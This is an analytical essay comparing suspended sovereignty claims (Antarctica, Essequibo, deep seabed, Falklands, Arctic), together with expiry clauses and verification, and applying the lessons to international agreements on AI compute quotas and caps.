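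The protocol has one way out, which IPS Journal regards as the real danger. If a review conference adopts a change to the ban and the change has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving the protocol, and it leaves two years later. Nobody could leave by this route before 2053. No single government can open the route, because the conference must first adopt an amendment that includes a full set of mining rules, and seven of the 26 can block that. A state that left would be free of the ban but would still belong to the Antarctic Treaty, and Article IV would still leave the ownership of the ore unsettled.

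### Suspending a claim and banning what makes it valuable

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty suspends claims but leaves states free to use the land, while Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol bans mining no matter who owns the land. Suspending claims was enough in 1959, but it would not have been enough for mining. As in the earlier example of two states competing for a prize, a rule that activity cannot strengthen a claim does not deter a state that can profit from control alone.

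A ban can deter such a state only if the state expects to lose more from sanctions, lost cooperation or rivals breaking the ban too than it would gain from the mine. Members of a ban therefore have to watch one another and be ready to respond, whereas under a simple no-gain rule they can often ignore what a rival builds.

The 1988 convention took a third approach, which would have kept the claims suspended while allowing mineral activity under joint management. This required far more agreement than either of the other approaches, because governments had to settle who sat on which committee, who paid whom and who could veto decisions. A ban avoided nearly all of those questions, which may be why its negotiators finished in under a year.

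Nobody was mining in Antarctica when the treaty parties banned it in 1991, so no company lost a mine and no government lost revenue. Russia's seismic surveys are the closest thing to a test of the ban so far. Alan Hemmings, quoted in Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024), calls them prospecting that "shouldn't be happening at all". The ban has lasted, but it has not yet been tested by a deposit that would be profitable to mine.

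### The challenge from outside

While the treaty's members discussed how to manage the minerals, other countries asked why those members should get to decide. On 29 September 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that it should turn to Antarctica now that it had finished negotiating the law of the sea. The following year Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda got the "Question of Antarctica" onto the Assembly's agenda. The opening speaker in the first debate, recorded in the United Nations' *Question of Antarctica* (1983), called Antigua and Barbuda "my tiny island State".

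Malaysia was cautious at first. In October 1983 The Christian Science Monitor (*United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'*) reported that Malaysia and most other developing countries were not calling Antarctica the common heritage of mankind. Under that principle, no state may own the resources and all are entitled to a share of the benefits. The new law of the sea applied it to the deep seabed. Beck (2009), in *The United Nations and Antarctica*, describes a nine-hour committee discussion that November, which ended in a resolution.

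The demands soon grew. *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reported that the Organization of African Unity and the Non-Aligned Movement had in essence declared Antarctica the common heritage of mankind. In 1986, General Assembly resolution 41/88 called on the Consultative Parties to stop negotiating about minerals "until such time as all members of the international community can participate fully".

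The Consultative Parties carried on, as they were legally free to do, and adopted the minerals convention in 1988. Nineteen governments signed it after the UN resolution, and it failed because two Consultative Parties refused it. This history does not support the claim in The Strategist's *The Moon's Artemis Accords are no blueprint for mining Antarctica* (2024) that the UN defeated the convention. At most, the UN debates made it harder to defend in public.

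The campaign probably had more effect on who could vote. The treaty had 12 voting members in 1959, 16 in October 1983, 22 by 1989, including China, and 26 by 1991. Only three more have gained a vote in the 35 years since. The members also let more states take part, and 13 of the 16 parties without a vote joined in adopting the 1988 convention. Voting membership grew fastest while the members' right to decide was under attack, but not all of this growth was a response to Malaysia, since some of the new voters had been planning expeditions for years.

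The mining ban also left less to divide. The UN discussed Antarctica every year at first, then every two years, and then every three (Beck, 2006, *The United Nations and Antarctica, 2005*). Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 but still has no vote.

### Were these claims worth preserving?

Some critics object to what the treaty froze as well as to who decided. A state might justify a claim to an island, a harbour or the ground around a station by arguing that its people discovered the place, worked there or built something. It is hard to see how the same reasons justify claiming a wedge of ice that reaches to the South Pole, most of which nobody from the claimant country had ever visited. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea. Several Antarctic claims similarly rest on activity in a small part of a vast area.

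The claimants' other arguments are no better. Australia and New Zealand received their sectors from Britain, which supports their claims only if Britain had a right to give the sectors away. Argentina and Chile rely on a division of the world between Spain and Portugal that other countries rejected at the time. They also cite their nearness to Antarctica, although about a thousand kilometres of sea separate them from it. Past sealing and whaling are an especially awkward basis for a claim, since the hunters nearly wiped out some of the species they hunted.

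If the claims were this weak, Article IV benefited the claimants considerably. It preserved their claims without requiring them to defend any, and it barred everyone else who joined from making one. The legal scholar Shirley Scott has described Article IV as imperialism. One reason to take the charge seriously is that some of the states left out in 1959 were not yet independent, as IPS Journal points out. The treaty fixed who could hold a claim shortly before those states could have objected.

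Recent writers from the Global South add that Antarctica now affects countries that have no say in it. In an essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Irfan Sadik, a Bangladeshi researcher, argues that melting ice threatens Bangladesh, the Maldives and Tuvalu while richer countries run the Antarctic meetings. He proposes giving seats to the states most at risk. Seats would not slow the melting, which depends on emissions from elsewhere that the meetings do not control. The complaint that a vote requires an expensive Antarctic research programme is stronger, since Tuvalu is unlikely ever to afford one.

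Defenders of the treaty can reply that a fairer settlement was never on offer. The American plan of 1948 and India's two attempts to involve the UN had already failed. Without Article IV, there would probably have been a race for territory, which India and Malaysia would have lost. This is a good defence of what the twelve governments did in 1959, but a weaker one of leaving things as they are, since a fairer settlement was unavailable largely because of the states that benefited from not having one.

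### Whom does a freeze favour?

The answer depends on what would have happened without the freeze. Compared with an open race for territory, it affected four types of state quite differently.

| Position in 1959 | In an open race | Under the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| A claim but modest means, such as New Zealand | Probably loses land to a superpower | Keeps its whole claim |
| No claim but great means, such as the United States | Could take the most | Gets access everywhere but no title |
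| No claim, but powerful later, such as China | Arrives late but can use its strength | Can earn a vote but cannot make a claim |
| No claim and few means, such as Antigua and Barbuda | Gets nothing | Gets no claim and, in practice, no vote |

The smaller claimants benefited most clearly from the freeze, because it preserved their nominal claims to territory they could never have physically defended. It favoured states that had made claims early over states that became powerful later. This was different from favouring those in possession in the ordinary sense, since hardly any state possessed much of Antarctica. China has the most reason to resent this, though it has also gained secure access to the continent.

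For the poorest outsiders, the mining ban mattered more than the freeze. If the 1988 convention had taken effect, companies sponsored by a few rich states might by now have been selling Antarctic oil on terms set by committees on which most countries had no seat. The ban has kept the minerals in the ground, so a later generation could still divide them more fairly. But the treaty's members would have to reopen the question, and nothing in the treaty obliges them to.

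## Which other suspended claims lasted, and does an end date help?

The Antarctic freeze may have lasted because of its wording, because the land was worth so little, or because leaving the treaty is slow. One case is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Governments have also suspended claims to a forest, an ocean floor and a group of islands, with quite different results.

### Twelve years in the Essequibo

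The Essequibo region makes up the western two-thirds of Guyana and is rich in gold, diamonds and bauxite. In 1899 an arbitral tribunal awarded it to Britain, which then ruled Guyana, and gave Venezuela the mouth of the Orinoco River. Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* that Venezuela respected the border for more than six decades. In 1962 Venezuela told the United Nations that the award was a political deal made without its knowledge.

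Britain, Venezuela and British Guiana signed the Geneva Agreement in February 1966, three months before Guyana became independent. Article V of the agreement repeats the Antarctic Treaty's without-prejudice clause and no-gain rule almost word for word. The Antarctic formula was therefore tried a second time, in a place with inhabitants, minerals and soldiers on both sides of the border.

It did not keep the peace. Later in 1966 Venezuela occupied Guyana's half of Ankoko, an island in a border river. A joint commission had four years to find a practical settlement, but the two sides disagreed from the start about its task, according to the International Court of Justice's *Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* (2020). Guyana wanted to discuss whether the 1899 award was void, and Venezuela wanted to discuss territory. In February 1970 Venezuelan troops on Ankoko fired on a Guyanese army post. According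 to *The Protocol of Port of Spain (1970)*, a chapter from a Guyanese history of the dispute, their commander apologised four days later and said he had been away.

Guyana then asked for neutral observers on the border, but Venezuela refused. Venezuela proposed a new arbitration. Guyana replied that Venezuela could reject a second award as easily as the first, and suggested the International Court of Justice, which Venezuela also refused. The remaining option was a plain moratorium, and Eric Williams, the prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, helped the two governments agree on one.

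Guyana, Venezuela and Britain signed the Protocol of Port of Spain on 18 June 1970. For twelve years neither Guyana nor Venezuela would assert a claim to the other's territory, and both would stop looking for a way to settle the dispute. The protocol would renew automatically unless one of them ended it, in which case the Geneva procedure would start again. Officials also drafted an undertaking that Venezuela would stop issuing maps and stamps that referred to its claim, but ministers never signed it.

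Guyana governed the region throughout, so waiting suited it better than it suited Venezuela. Shridath Ramphal, the minister who negotiated for Guyana, hoped the protocol would keep renewing indefinitely. The Venezuelan government never submitted the protocol to Congress, reportedly because people in both main parties had doubts.

*The termination of the Protocol of Port of Spain*, from the same history, describes how a Caracas newspaper stirred up support for the claim before Guyana's president, Forbes Burnham, visited in April 1981. Just after the visit, Venezuela announced that it would not renew the protocol, which lapsed on 18 June 1982. Venezuela also opposed a large hydroelectric dam Guyana planned on the upper Mazaruni River, inside the disputed region. Under the no-gain rule, the dam could not have improved Guyana's title, but it would still have given Guyana electricity and a much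 firmer hold on the area.

Nothing was ready to replace it, since the two governments had suspended the search for a settlement along with the claims. Chile's 1948 plan for Antarctica, by contrast, had set aside the suspension period for studying a solution. Three successive United Nations envoys tried to mediate between 1990 and 2014 without success. In 2015 ExxonMobil found a great deal of oil off Guyana's coast, and in 2018 Guyana took the border dispute to the International Court of Justice.

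The Court finished its hearings in May 2026, and a judgment could come in the first three months of 2027, according to Ignite News' *Guyana again rules out border talks with Venezuela, awaits ICJ ruling* (2026). Venezuela's acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, has already rejected it. Her government holds that the Geneva Agreement requires direct talks, according to De La Cruz's *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba and disowns interference* (2026). Guyana cites the same agreement as the source of the Court's authority.

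In September, a senior US State Department official suggested that Guyana consider giving up some of the land, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump official floated ceding Guyanese territory to Venezuela, Reuters* (2026). The American embassy in Guyana later said that US policy had not changed.

### An ocean floor that nobody could afford to mine

In 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, warned the United Nations that industrial countries might soon divide up the deep ocean floor. Parts of it are covered with potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The General Assembly responded in December 1969 with resolution 2574 D, which declared that until an international regime existed, states and companies were "bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and that no claim to any part of it would be recognised.

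This moratorium had no end date, and was to last until governments agreed on something better. It was legally much weaker than the Antarctic Treaty, because Assembly resolutions of this type do not bind states. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, and the United States and the Soviet Union voted against. Nobody mined the deep seabed commercially anyway, because it was too expensive to lift nodules from four or five kilometres down.

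The settlement came in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which made the deep seabed's resources the common heritage of mankind and gave the International Seabed Authority the power to license mining there. The convention came into force in 1994, after industrial countries obtained changes to the mining rules. The Authority has since issued about thirty exploration contracts, but its members have argued for years over the rules for mining itself.

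The United States never joined. A 1980 law, passed as a stopgap until a treaty existed, lets the government license American companies to mine the deep seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these licences. Within a week, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had been exploring under the Authority's contracts, applied through its American subsidiary for a site in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In January 2026 the responsible American agency let companies apply for exploration and mining together. The Authority's secretary-general and China objected that no country may license mining there on its own.

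The 1980 law expressly disclaims American sovereignty over the seabed or ownership of it. A no-gain rule would therefore hardly constrain the United States, which asserts no title that the rule could block. The company wants the nodules and has no further use for that patch of seabed once a ship has lifted them. Antarctic minerals raised the same problem in the 1980s, but this time a government with the means to proceed alone has begun to do so.

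### Setting the Falklands aside in order to talk

Britain and Argentina broke off diplomatic relations over the 1982 Falklands War. On 19 October 1989, they issued a joint statement in Madrid that let them discuss almost everything except who owned the islands. Under its second paragraph, nothing in that meeting or similar later ones would change either government's position on the Falklands, South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands, or count as accepting the other's. No action taken "as a consequence and in implementation of" what they agreed could support or undermine either position.

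This no-gain rule is much narrower than the one in Antarctica. It covers activities both governments agree to, such as a joint survey of fish stocks, but not a fishing licence or an oil well that one side approves alone. Britain and the islanders could therefore go on governing, licensing and drilling, and Argentina had to go on protesting.

The formula soon proved useful. Consular relations resumed at once and full diplomatic relations in February 1990. A joint fisheries commission followed that year, then a declaration on oil in 1995 and an agreement on flights in 1999.

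Much of this cooperation later ended. In 2005 the islands' government moved to grant fishing rights lasting up to 25 years, and the commission stopped meeting. Argentina withdrew from the oil declaration in 2007 and abandoned a 2016 communiqué on cooperation in 2023. But in September 2024 the two foreign ministers used the 1989 formula again to arrange flights, visits to war graves and talks on fisheries.

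The formula has so far lasted 37 years, longer than several of the agreements it made possible, and this is probably because it requires very little of either government. It has not slowed the use of the islands' resources. Fishing licences are the islanders' main source of income, and in December 2025 two companies decided to go ahead with the Sea Lion oil field north of the islands, under licences that Argentina considers illegal.

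### Why the Arctic did not copy the Antarctic

People proposed a treaty like Antarctica's for the Arctic in the 1970s and 1980s, and again after August 2007, when a Russian expedition planted a flag on the seabed at the North Pole. In October 2008 the European Parliament called for a treaty inspired by the Antarctic one, while acknowledging that people live in the Arctic.

In May 2008 the five Arctic coastal states, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Russia and the United States, met at Ilulissat in Greenland and declared that they saw "no need to develop a new comprehensive international legal regime" for the Arctic Ocean. An Antarctic-style freeze would have required them to set aside rights they already held. Almost all the land in the Arctic has an undisputed owner, and the law of the sea gives that owner rights to the fish and the seabed for a long way offshore. Russia and the United States also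 had submarines under the ice that neither wanted to withdraw.

Smaller parts of the Antarctic model did transfer to other disputes. Canada regards the Northwest Passage as its internal waters, and the United States regards it as an international strait. In 1988 they agreed that the United States would ask for Canada's consent before sending icebreakers there, and that neither the agreement "nor any practice thereunder" would affect either country's legal position. The United States can therefore ask for consent without conceding that it has to.

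In 2018 nine states and the European Union also agreed to ban commercial fishing in the high seas around the North Pole. The ban took effect in June 2021. It lasts sixteen years, then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects. The promise was easy to make because ice had covered those waters for most of the year and nobody fished there commercially.

### What the cases have in common

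| Case | Main terms | Duration | What moving first could bring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Claims preserved, no gain from any activity, no new claims | Since 1961, no end date | A station and the ground around it | No new claims by any party |
| Essequibo protocol | No claims asserted, search for a settlement suspended | 1970–82, renewable | Land, minerals, a dam | Venezuela ended it, and the case is now in court |
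| Deep seabed resolution | No mining and no recognition of claims until a regime exists | From 1969 until the 1982 convention took over | Very little then, possibly valuable metals now | A settlement that the United States is bypassing |
| Falklands formula | No gain from jointly agreed acts | Since 1989, no end date | Fish and oil | Useful for talks, with no limit on unilateral use |
| Arctic-wide treaty | Proposals modelled on Antarctica | Never adopted | Most rights already had owners | The coastal states refused |
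| Arctic fishing ban | No commercial fishing on the central high seas | 2021–37, renewable | Almost nothing yet | In force, not yet tested by a fishery |

The value of controlling a disputed place explains more of this than the agreement's wording, which explains little. The Geneva Agreement had nearly the same no-gain rule as the Antarctic Treaty, yet within a year one party had put soldiers on the other's half of an island. Where a state could earn money from a disputed place, the suspension either ended or, as in the Falklands, did not restrict that activity.

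In the Essequibo and the Falklands, the pressure to end the wait came from the excluded side, which lost patience while the other side held the territory and could develop it. On the seabed, the pressure came from the United States, which expects its companies to be among the first able to mine and so loses more than most countries by waiting.

The number of parties probably matters too. Venezuela could end the protocol alone, and only one rival was likely to object strongly, whereas a state that broke the Antarctic freeze would revive several rivals' claims at once.

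The six cases in the table differ in nearly every respect, so they cannot show how much any one feature contributes. They are also not independent, because the Geneva Agreement and the 1989 formula both borrowed from Article IV. The cases were chosen for their different outcomes, which helps in finding possible explanations but not in estimating how often suspensions fail. Successful suspensions may also be easy to overlook. Few people outside the two governments, for example, have much reason to think about the icebreaker agreement.

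A different choice of cases might have supported a more hopeful conclusion. In 1979 Malaysia and Thailand set aside a dispute over part of the Gulf of Thailand for fifty years and agreed to share whatever they found under the seabed. They found gas, have produced it since 2005, and split the income equally. This suggests that parties can suspend claims to something valuable, but that they need to agree on who gets the income in the meantime, which neither Article IV nor the Protocol of Port of Spain did.

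The Essequibo case shows that a no-gain rule is not enough to preserve a truce, and the Malaysian case shows that a truce can survive even when a resource is profitable.

### The case for an expiry date

The philosopher William MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless somebody renews them. He argues in the Forethought essay on improving the future that advanced AI could otherwise make commitments last indefinitely. The essay cites Thomas Jefferson, who held that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years" because the earth belongs to the living.

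The essay's historical example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. After five years they began to negotiate definitive ones, which came into force four years later. The essay argues that the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join a project the United States dominated.

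Other countries could accept a poor bargain in 1964 because they expected to be in a better position to negotiate later. The American company Comsat held a majority of the votes under Intelsat's interim terms, and the definitive agreement limited any member to 40 per cent. An expiry date is much less attractive to a state that expects to be weaker when the date arrives. Intelsat's members were also building a satellite system together, so all of them stood to lose if the talks failed, whereas Guyana and Venezuela had no joint project to protect in 1982.

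An end date could also have helped the countries that the Antarctic Treaty left out. If the treaty had required a new agreement in 1991, India, China and Brazil, by then Consultative Parties, would have helped renegotiate the terms that twelve governments set in 1959. Because the treaty had no end date, they had to accept Article IV as written.

### What happens as the date approaches

The danger of an end date is that states prepare for it. In the earlier example of two states competing for a prize, both start building once they think it more likely than not that the freeze will collapse and that presence will then count. Suppose the freeze has a twelve-year term and a station takes two years to build. Neither state needs to hurry in the early years. In the tenth year, each must guess whether the other will renew, and if one starts building, the other has reason to think its rival won't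 renew.

Japan planned battleships that would exceed treaty limits while those limits were still in force. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and allowed any party to end it at the close of 1936 with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, when its designers were already planning much larger ships. In November 1937, the yard at Kure laid down the Yamato, a battleship of well over 60,000 tons.

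Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* discusses the same weakness in an agreement to cap the computing power developers may use to train an AI system. Developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the last months preparing to exceed it, and anyone who wanted it lifted would know when to lobby. Still, a fixed time limit has advantages. Everyone can tell when it has passed, states are used to such terms, and it can serve as a stopgap while they work out something better.

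Finke compares the exit terms of several arms control and environmental agreements, including the Washington treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies conditions that would end the whole agreement. Their exit terms mostly cover a member that wants to leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose. For AI, Finke recommends an agreement with a fixed period and a new organisation that exists from the start. When the period ends, the organisation would set the conditions under which developers may safely go further. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

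This plan is considerably safer than a plain expiry because the date does not simply release everyone. However, the disagreement would move to the new organisation, whose members would have to agree on when AI development is safe enough. A deadline can make them meet, but it does not guarantee agreement. Under the Seabed Authority's rules, once a member says that a company intends to apply, the Authority has two years to finish the mining regulations. The island state of Nauru triggered this deadline in 2021, and it passed in July 2023 with the regulations unfinished.

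Finke also proposes letting a state leave on four months' notice, because the fastest known construction of a large AI data centre took about that long. If an outsider began to build one, members would have time to respond before losing their lead. Finke puts this at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements, so it is short but not unusual. Leaving the Antarctic Treaty through its review procedure takes at least four years. Four months would give the other members little time to persuade a government to stay, and the shorter the notice, the more a state could gain by leaving first. But a state that could not leave quickly might refuse to sign, so Finke ranks preserving sovereignty above ease of verification.

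### Who has to act when the time is up?

Dated and open-ended agreements differ less than they seem to, because a dated agreement can also continue by default. The Protocol of Port of Spain would have continued if both governments had done nothing in 1982, but it ended because one government could end it alone. The Malaysian–Thai agreement has a date in 2029, but by its terms the arrangement continues if the two countries have not settled their boundary by then. In Antarctica, no date forces a decision, and no country has yet begun the long process of leaving the treaty. MacAskill's reauthorisation clauses reverse this default, since an institution would end unless its members acted to keep it.

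Letting a freeze on rival claims expire if talks fail seems dangerous. When a temporary law expires without a replacement, a country usually goes back to its older law, but when a freeze expires, the rivals can press their claims again, possibly after years in which one of them has become much stronger. It would be safer to set a date for the negotiations and let the freeze continue until the parties agree on a replacement.

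The no-gain rule should continue after the end date. The Geneva Agreement remained in force when the protocol lapsed, so Guyana still cannot improve its title to the Essequibo by building roads and mines there. The International Court of Justice also declined in 2020 to consider claims arising from events after the agreement was signed. This protects Venezuela's legal position, but Venezuela receives none of the income.

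When a freeze continues by default, whoever does well under it has little reason to negotiate seriously. Guyana would happily have renewed the protocol indefinitely, and the Antarctic claimants have never needed to defend their claims in court. A possible compromise, which none of the agreements in the table includes, is to make the temporary terms gradually less favourable to the party that benefits from delay, for example by having it share more of its income each year.

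The right length is also hard to choose if AI greatly speeds up technological change. Twelve years was a modest delay in the Essequibo, but during an intelligence explosion it could cover more than a century of progress at the old pace. MacAskill suggests that a term could instead run in "subjective" time and end after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation. The term would then adjust to the pace of change, but a government could end it sooner by running more computers or prolong it by hiding some of those it had.

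## Could claims to computing power be suspended?

Chips already have owners. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Unlike the dispute over the Antarctic Peninsula, a dispute over compute would therefore concern claims about the future, whether to build without limit, to have an equal share or to use other countries' data centres on fair terms. A state that is ahead might also argue that future quotas should be based on current holdings.

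It is also harder to say who holds computing power than who holds land. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Suppose a Chinese developer trains its models in a Malaysian data centre rented from an American company. The American company owns the chips, but Malaysia could cut off their electricity. A quota system would have to decide whose allowance those chips use up. Epoch AI estimates that, by location, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so, and quotas based on current holdings would suit most of them badly.

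### Writing Article IV for chips

Most of Article IV could be applied to computing power fairly easily, at least on paper. Under the without-prejudice clause, signing would not change any country's position on what it may build or what share it is due. A country with many chips could sign without accepting anyone's right to limit it, as Australia signed without giving up its Antarctic sector. A country with few, such as Brazil, could reserve the right to ask for more later, much as the United States reserved its basis of claim in Antarctica. Each country could keep rejecting the other's view.

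Under the no-gain rule, nothing that a country built, bought or failed to build while the agreement lasted would count for or against it when the parties settled the shares. Including what a country failed to build would protect one that held back, because its rivals could otherwise argue ten years later that it had never needed much compute.

The last sentence of Article IV, which bans new and enlarged claims, is much harder to apply to computing power. In Antarctica a claim was an area marked on a map, and a state could add stations without enlarging it. A state would press a claim to computing power mainly by building data centres. If the ban covered only demands for a bigger share, states could easily obey it and keep building. If it also covered building, it would cap data centres, whereas the Antarctic Treaty never capped the number of stations.

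### Seventy units and thirty

Suppose two blocs hold all the world's compute, 70 units in the larger and 30 in the smaller. They expect to agree one day to divide access to it according to installed capacity. The smaller bloc could reach half the total by adding 40 units if the larger added none. But the larger bloc can anticipate this, and to keep its 70 per cent it must add seven units for every three its rival adds. If the smaller bloc adds 40, the larger adds about 93. The total then rises from 100 units to about 233, and both blocs have paid for the increase without changing their shares.

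Now suppose the blocs fix their shares by what each held on a reference date, say 1 January. Building more after that date can't raise a bloc's quota, so the race for quota stops. But the smaller bloc is held at 30 per cent. This settles the question of shares in favour of whoever was ahead on 1 January, rather than suspending it, so the smaller bloc has good reason to refuse.

Article IV's cut-off date of June 1961 only limited the evidence that states could use later, and did not rank the states. A compute agreement that followed this model more closely would let each bloc cite what it had built by the reference date, but nothing newer. The smaller bloc could still argue for half on grounds of population, need or equality.

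This version stops the race for quota without deciding the result in advance, but it works only if whoever decides the result disregards capacity built later. A court deciding who owns Graham Land could disregard later building there. No court is likely to divide the world's compute, so the blocs would have to bargain over it. A bloc that had grown from 30 units to 70 during the talks would then have a stronger position whatever the rule said, because it could walk away and keep all 70.

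The parties would also have to choose the date carefully. If they announced it in advance, everyone would hurry to build before it arrived, as states could have done in Antarctica between the treaty's signing and June 1961. A past date would avoid the rush but favour whoever was ahead at the time.

### Chips keep working while governments argue

A frozen claim to Antarctic ice earns nothing, whereas a data centre can earn money every day by running AI systems for paying customers. It can also run the experiments and the AI researchers that produce the next generation of models. If the larger bloc in the example keeps 70 units in use for five years while the parties discuss who is entitled to what, it gains five years of extra income and research that no later settlement can undo. As the earlier example about presence suggested, a no-gain rule cannot restrain a state that profits from control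 alone, and compute is an especially clear case of this.

Capacity is also growing very fast. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. A month later, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold.

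If the smaller bloc's computing power grew 2.6-fold a year while the larger bloc's stayed constant, the smaller bloc would go from 30 units to 70 in under eleven months. More than 60 per cent of the compute in place at the end of such a year would have been added during it, so moving a reference date by twelve months could change the shares a great deal. A treaty that counted raw computing power would also have missed a good part of the year's growth in what the chips could do, as the gap between the two November figures shows.

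Chips also lose their value quickly, though people disagree about how quickly. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), puts their useful life at one to three years and invites corrections. The investor Michael Burry has accused the big technology companies of pretending that their chips last longer than they do, and estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2025) reports both his claim and a note from the research firm Alpine Macro, which considers the fears overstated. Part of the loss comes from the arrival of better chips, so an agreement that slowed their arrival would probably keep old chips useful for longer.

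Even so, a bloc would have to keep buying chips to maintain its holdings, whereas Chile needed no supplies to maintain its claim in Antarctica. If chips last three years, the smaller bloc must replace 10 of its 30 units every year and the larger one about 23 of its 70. The smaller bloc may depend on its rival for the replacements. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The United States could therefore use export controls to shrink China's holdings without breaking a freeze on building. A right to 30 units would be worthless unless it included a right to buy replacement chips.

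### Inspecting a data centre

Any limit on compute needs a way to verify compliance. The existing draft treaties mostly limit what people may do with chips and leave open how many a country may own. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems that take more than 10^24 calculations to develop. States would report their own large stocks of chips and negotiate about outside inspectors later.

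*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is far more detailed. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if built soon, wrote it in 2025. They use the same limit of 10^24 calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. Training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller training runs would be unrestricted.

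To enforce this, each country would first have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. The threshold is low because a small cluster can also reach the forbidden level of training if it runs long enough. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years and 100,000 would need less than three hours. Owners would keep title to their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until somebody certified its destruction.

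Monitors would then check what the chips were doing. They could use resident inspectors, sealed cameras, and measurements of power and heat, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections than running a finished one, so chips on slow cables could serve customers but could hardly train anything large. A facility would have to switch its chips off if the monitors could not tell what it was doing.

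Data centres would be harder to inspect than Antarctic stations. Weapons are usually recognisable, but a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering questions about tax returns. Data centres also hold trade secrets, private messages and sometimes military work, so their owners have much more to fear from foreign inspectors than the staff of a weather station.

The draft agreement is stricter than the Antarctic Treaty about declared sites, which would be monitored continuously, but weaker about suspicious undeclared ones. Antarctic inspections need nobody's consent, whereas inspecting an undeclared site under the draft would require the consent of every member of an executive council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft compensates with whistleblowers and with spying by both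 countries, which would promise not to obstruct each other's satellites.

How well this would work depends on how much computing power someone is hiding. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could find a site with 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. Smuggling also makes the starting count uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

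This would cause particular trouble for quotas based on a reference date. Suppose a third of the smaller bloc's 30 units are smuggled. If the bloc declares only the legal 20, its share falls to 22 per cent. If it declares all 30, it admits to breaking its rival's export laws and may be asked to return the other 10. A quota based on holdings rewards a state for declaring every chip it has, and perhaps some it doesn't, whereas a limit on use rewards it for hiding chips, so inspectors would have to guard against both false declarations and concealment.

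### Is it anything more than arms control?

A sceptic could say that suspending claims to compute is either ineffective or nothing new. If the agreement lets everyone go on building, the stronger party can keep extending its lead and the frozen claims hardly matter. If it stops them from building, the cap is what limits them, not the suspension of claims, and diplomats have negotiated caps on weapons for a century without relying on the Antarctic model.

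The first half of this objection seems right. Nobody is negotiating quotas for compute, so nobody is buying chips to improve a future quota. Yet Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A no-gain rule would have prevented none of that spending, because it only removes the motive to build for a larger quota, and that motive will hardly exist until governments start to discuss quotas.

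The best reply is that the second half, the no-gain rule, could make a cap easier to sign. A bloc with 30 units of computing power has two reasons to refuse a cap at 30. It would be behind for as long as the cap lasts, and it might never get more, because all later talks would start from 30. The second fear gives it a reason to stall until it has built more. If the capped levels set no precedent under the treaty and are measured at a date already past, stalling gains the bloc nothing in later talks, though it still has to accept being behind for a while.

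Arms control has used a clause of this kind. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their long-range missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a more complete agreement. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online, allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 submarine launchers and the United States up to 710. But Article VII provided that these obligations "shall not prejudice the scope or terms" of later limits. The unequal freeze did not fix the later shares, since FAS records that in November 1974 the two governments agreed in Vladivostok on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers each.

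The negotiators of 1972 also dealt with some of the problems that a compute cap would raise. They counted submarines under construction as well as finished ones, and agreed to observe the limits from the day of signature so that neither side could rush to build more before the agreement took effect. They could not agree on whose total should include the submarines of America's NATO allies. The Soviet delegation wanted compensation if the allies built more, and the Americans rejected this twice. Negotiators of a compute cap would have the same disagreement over whose total should include chips in a Malaysian data centre.

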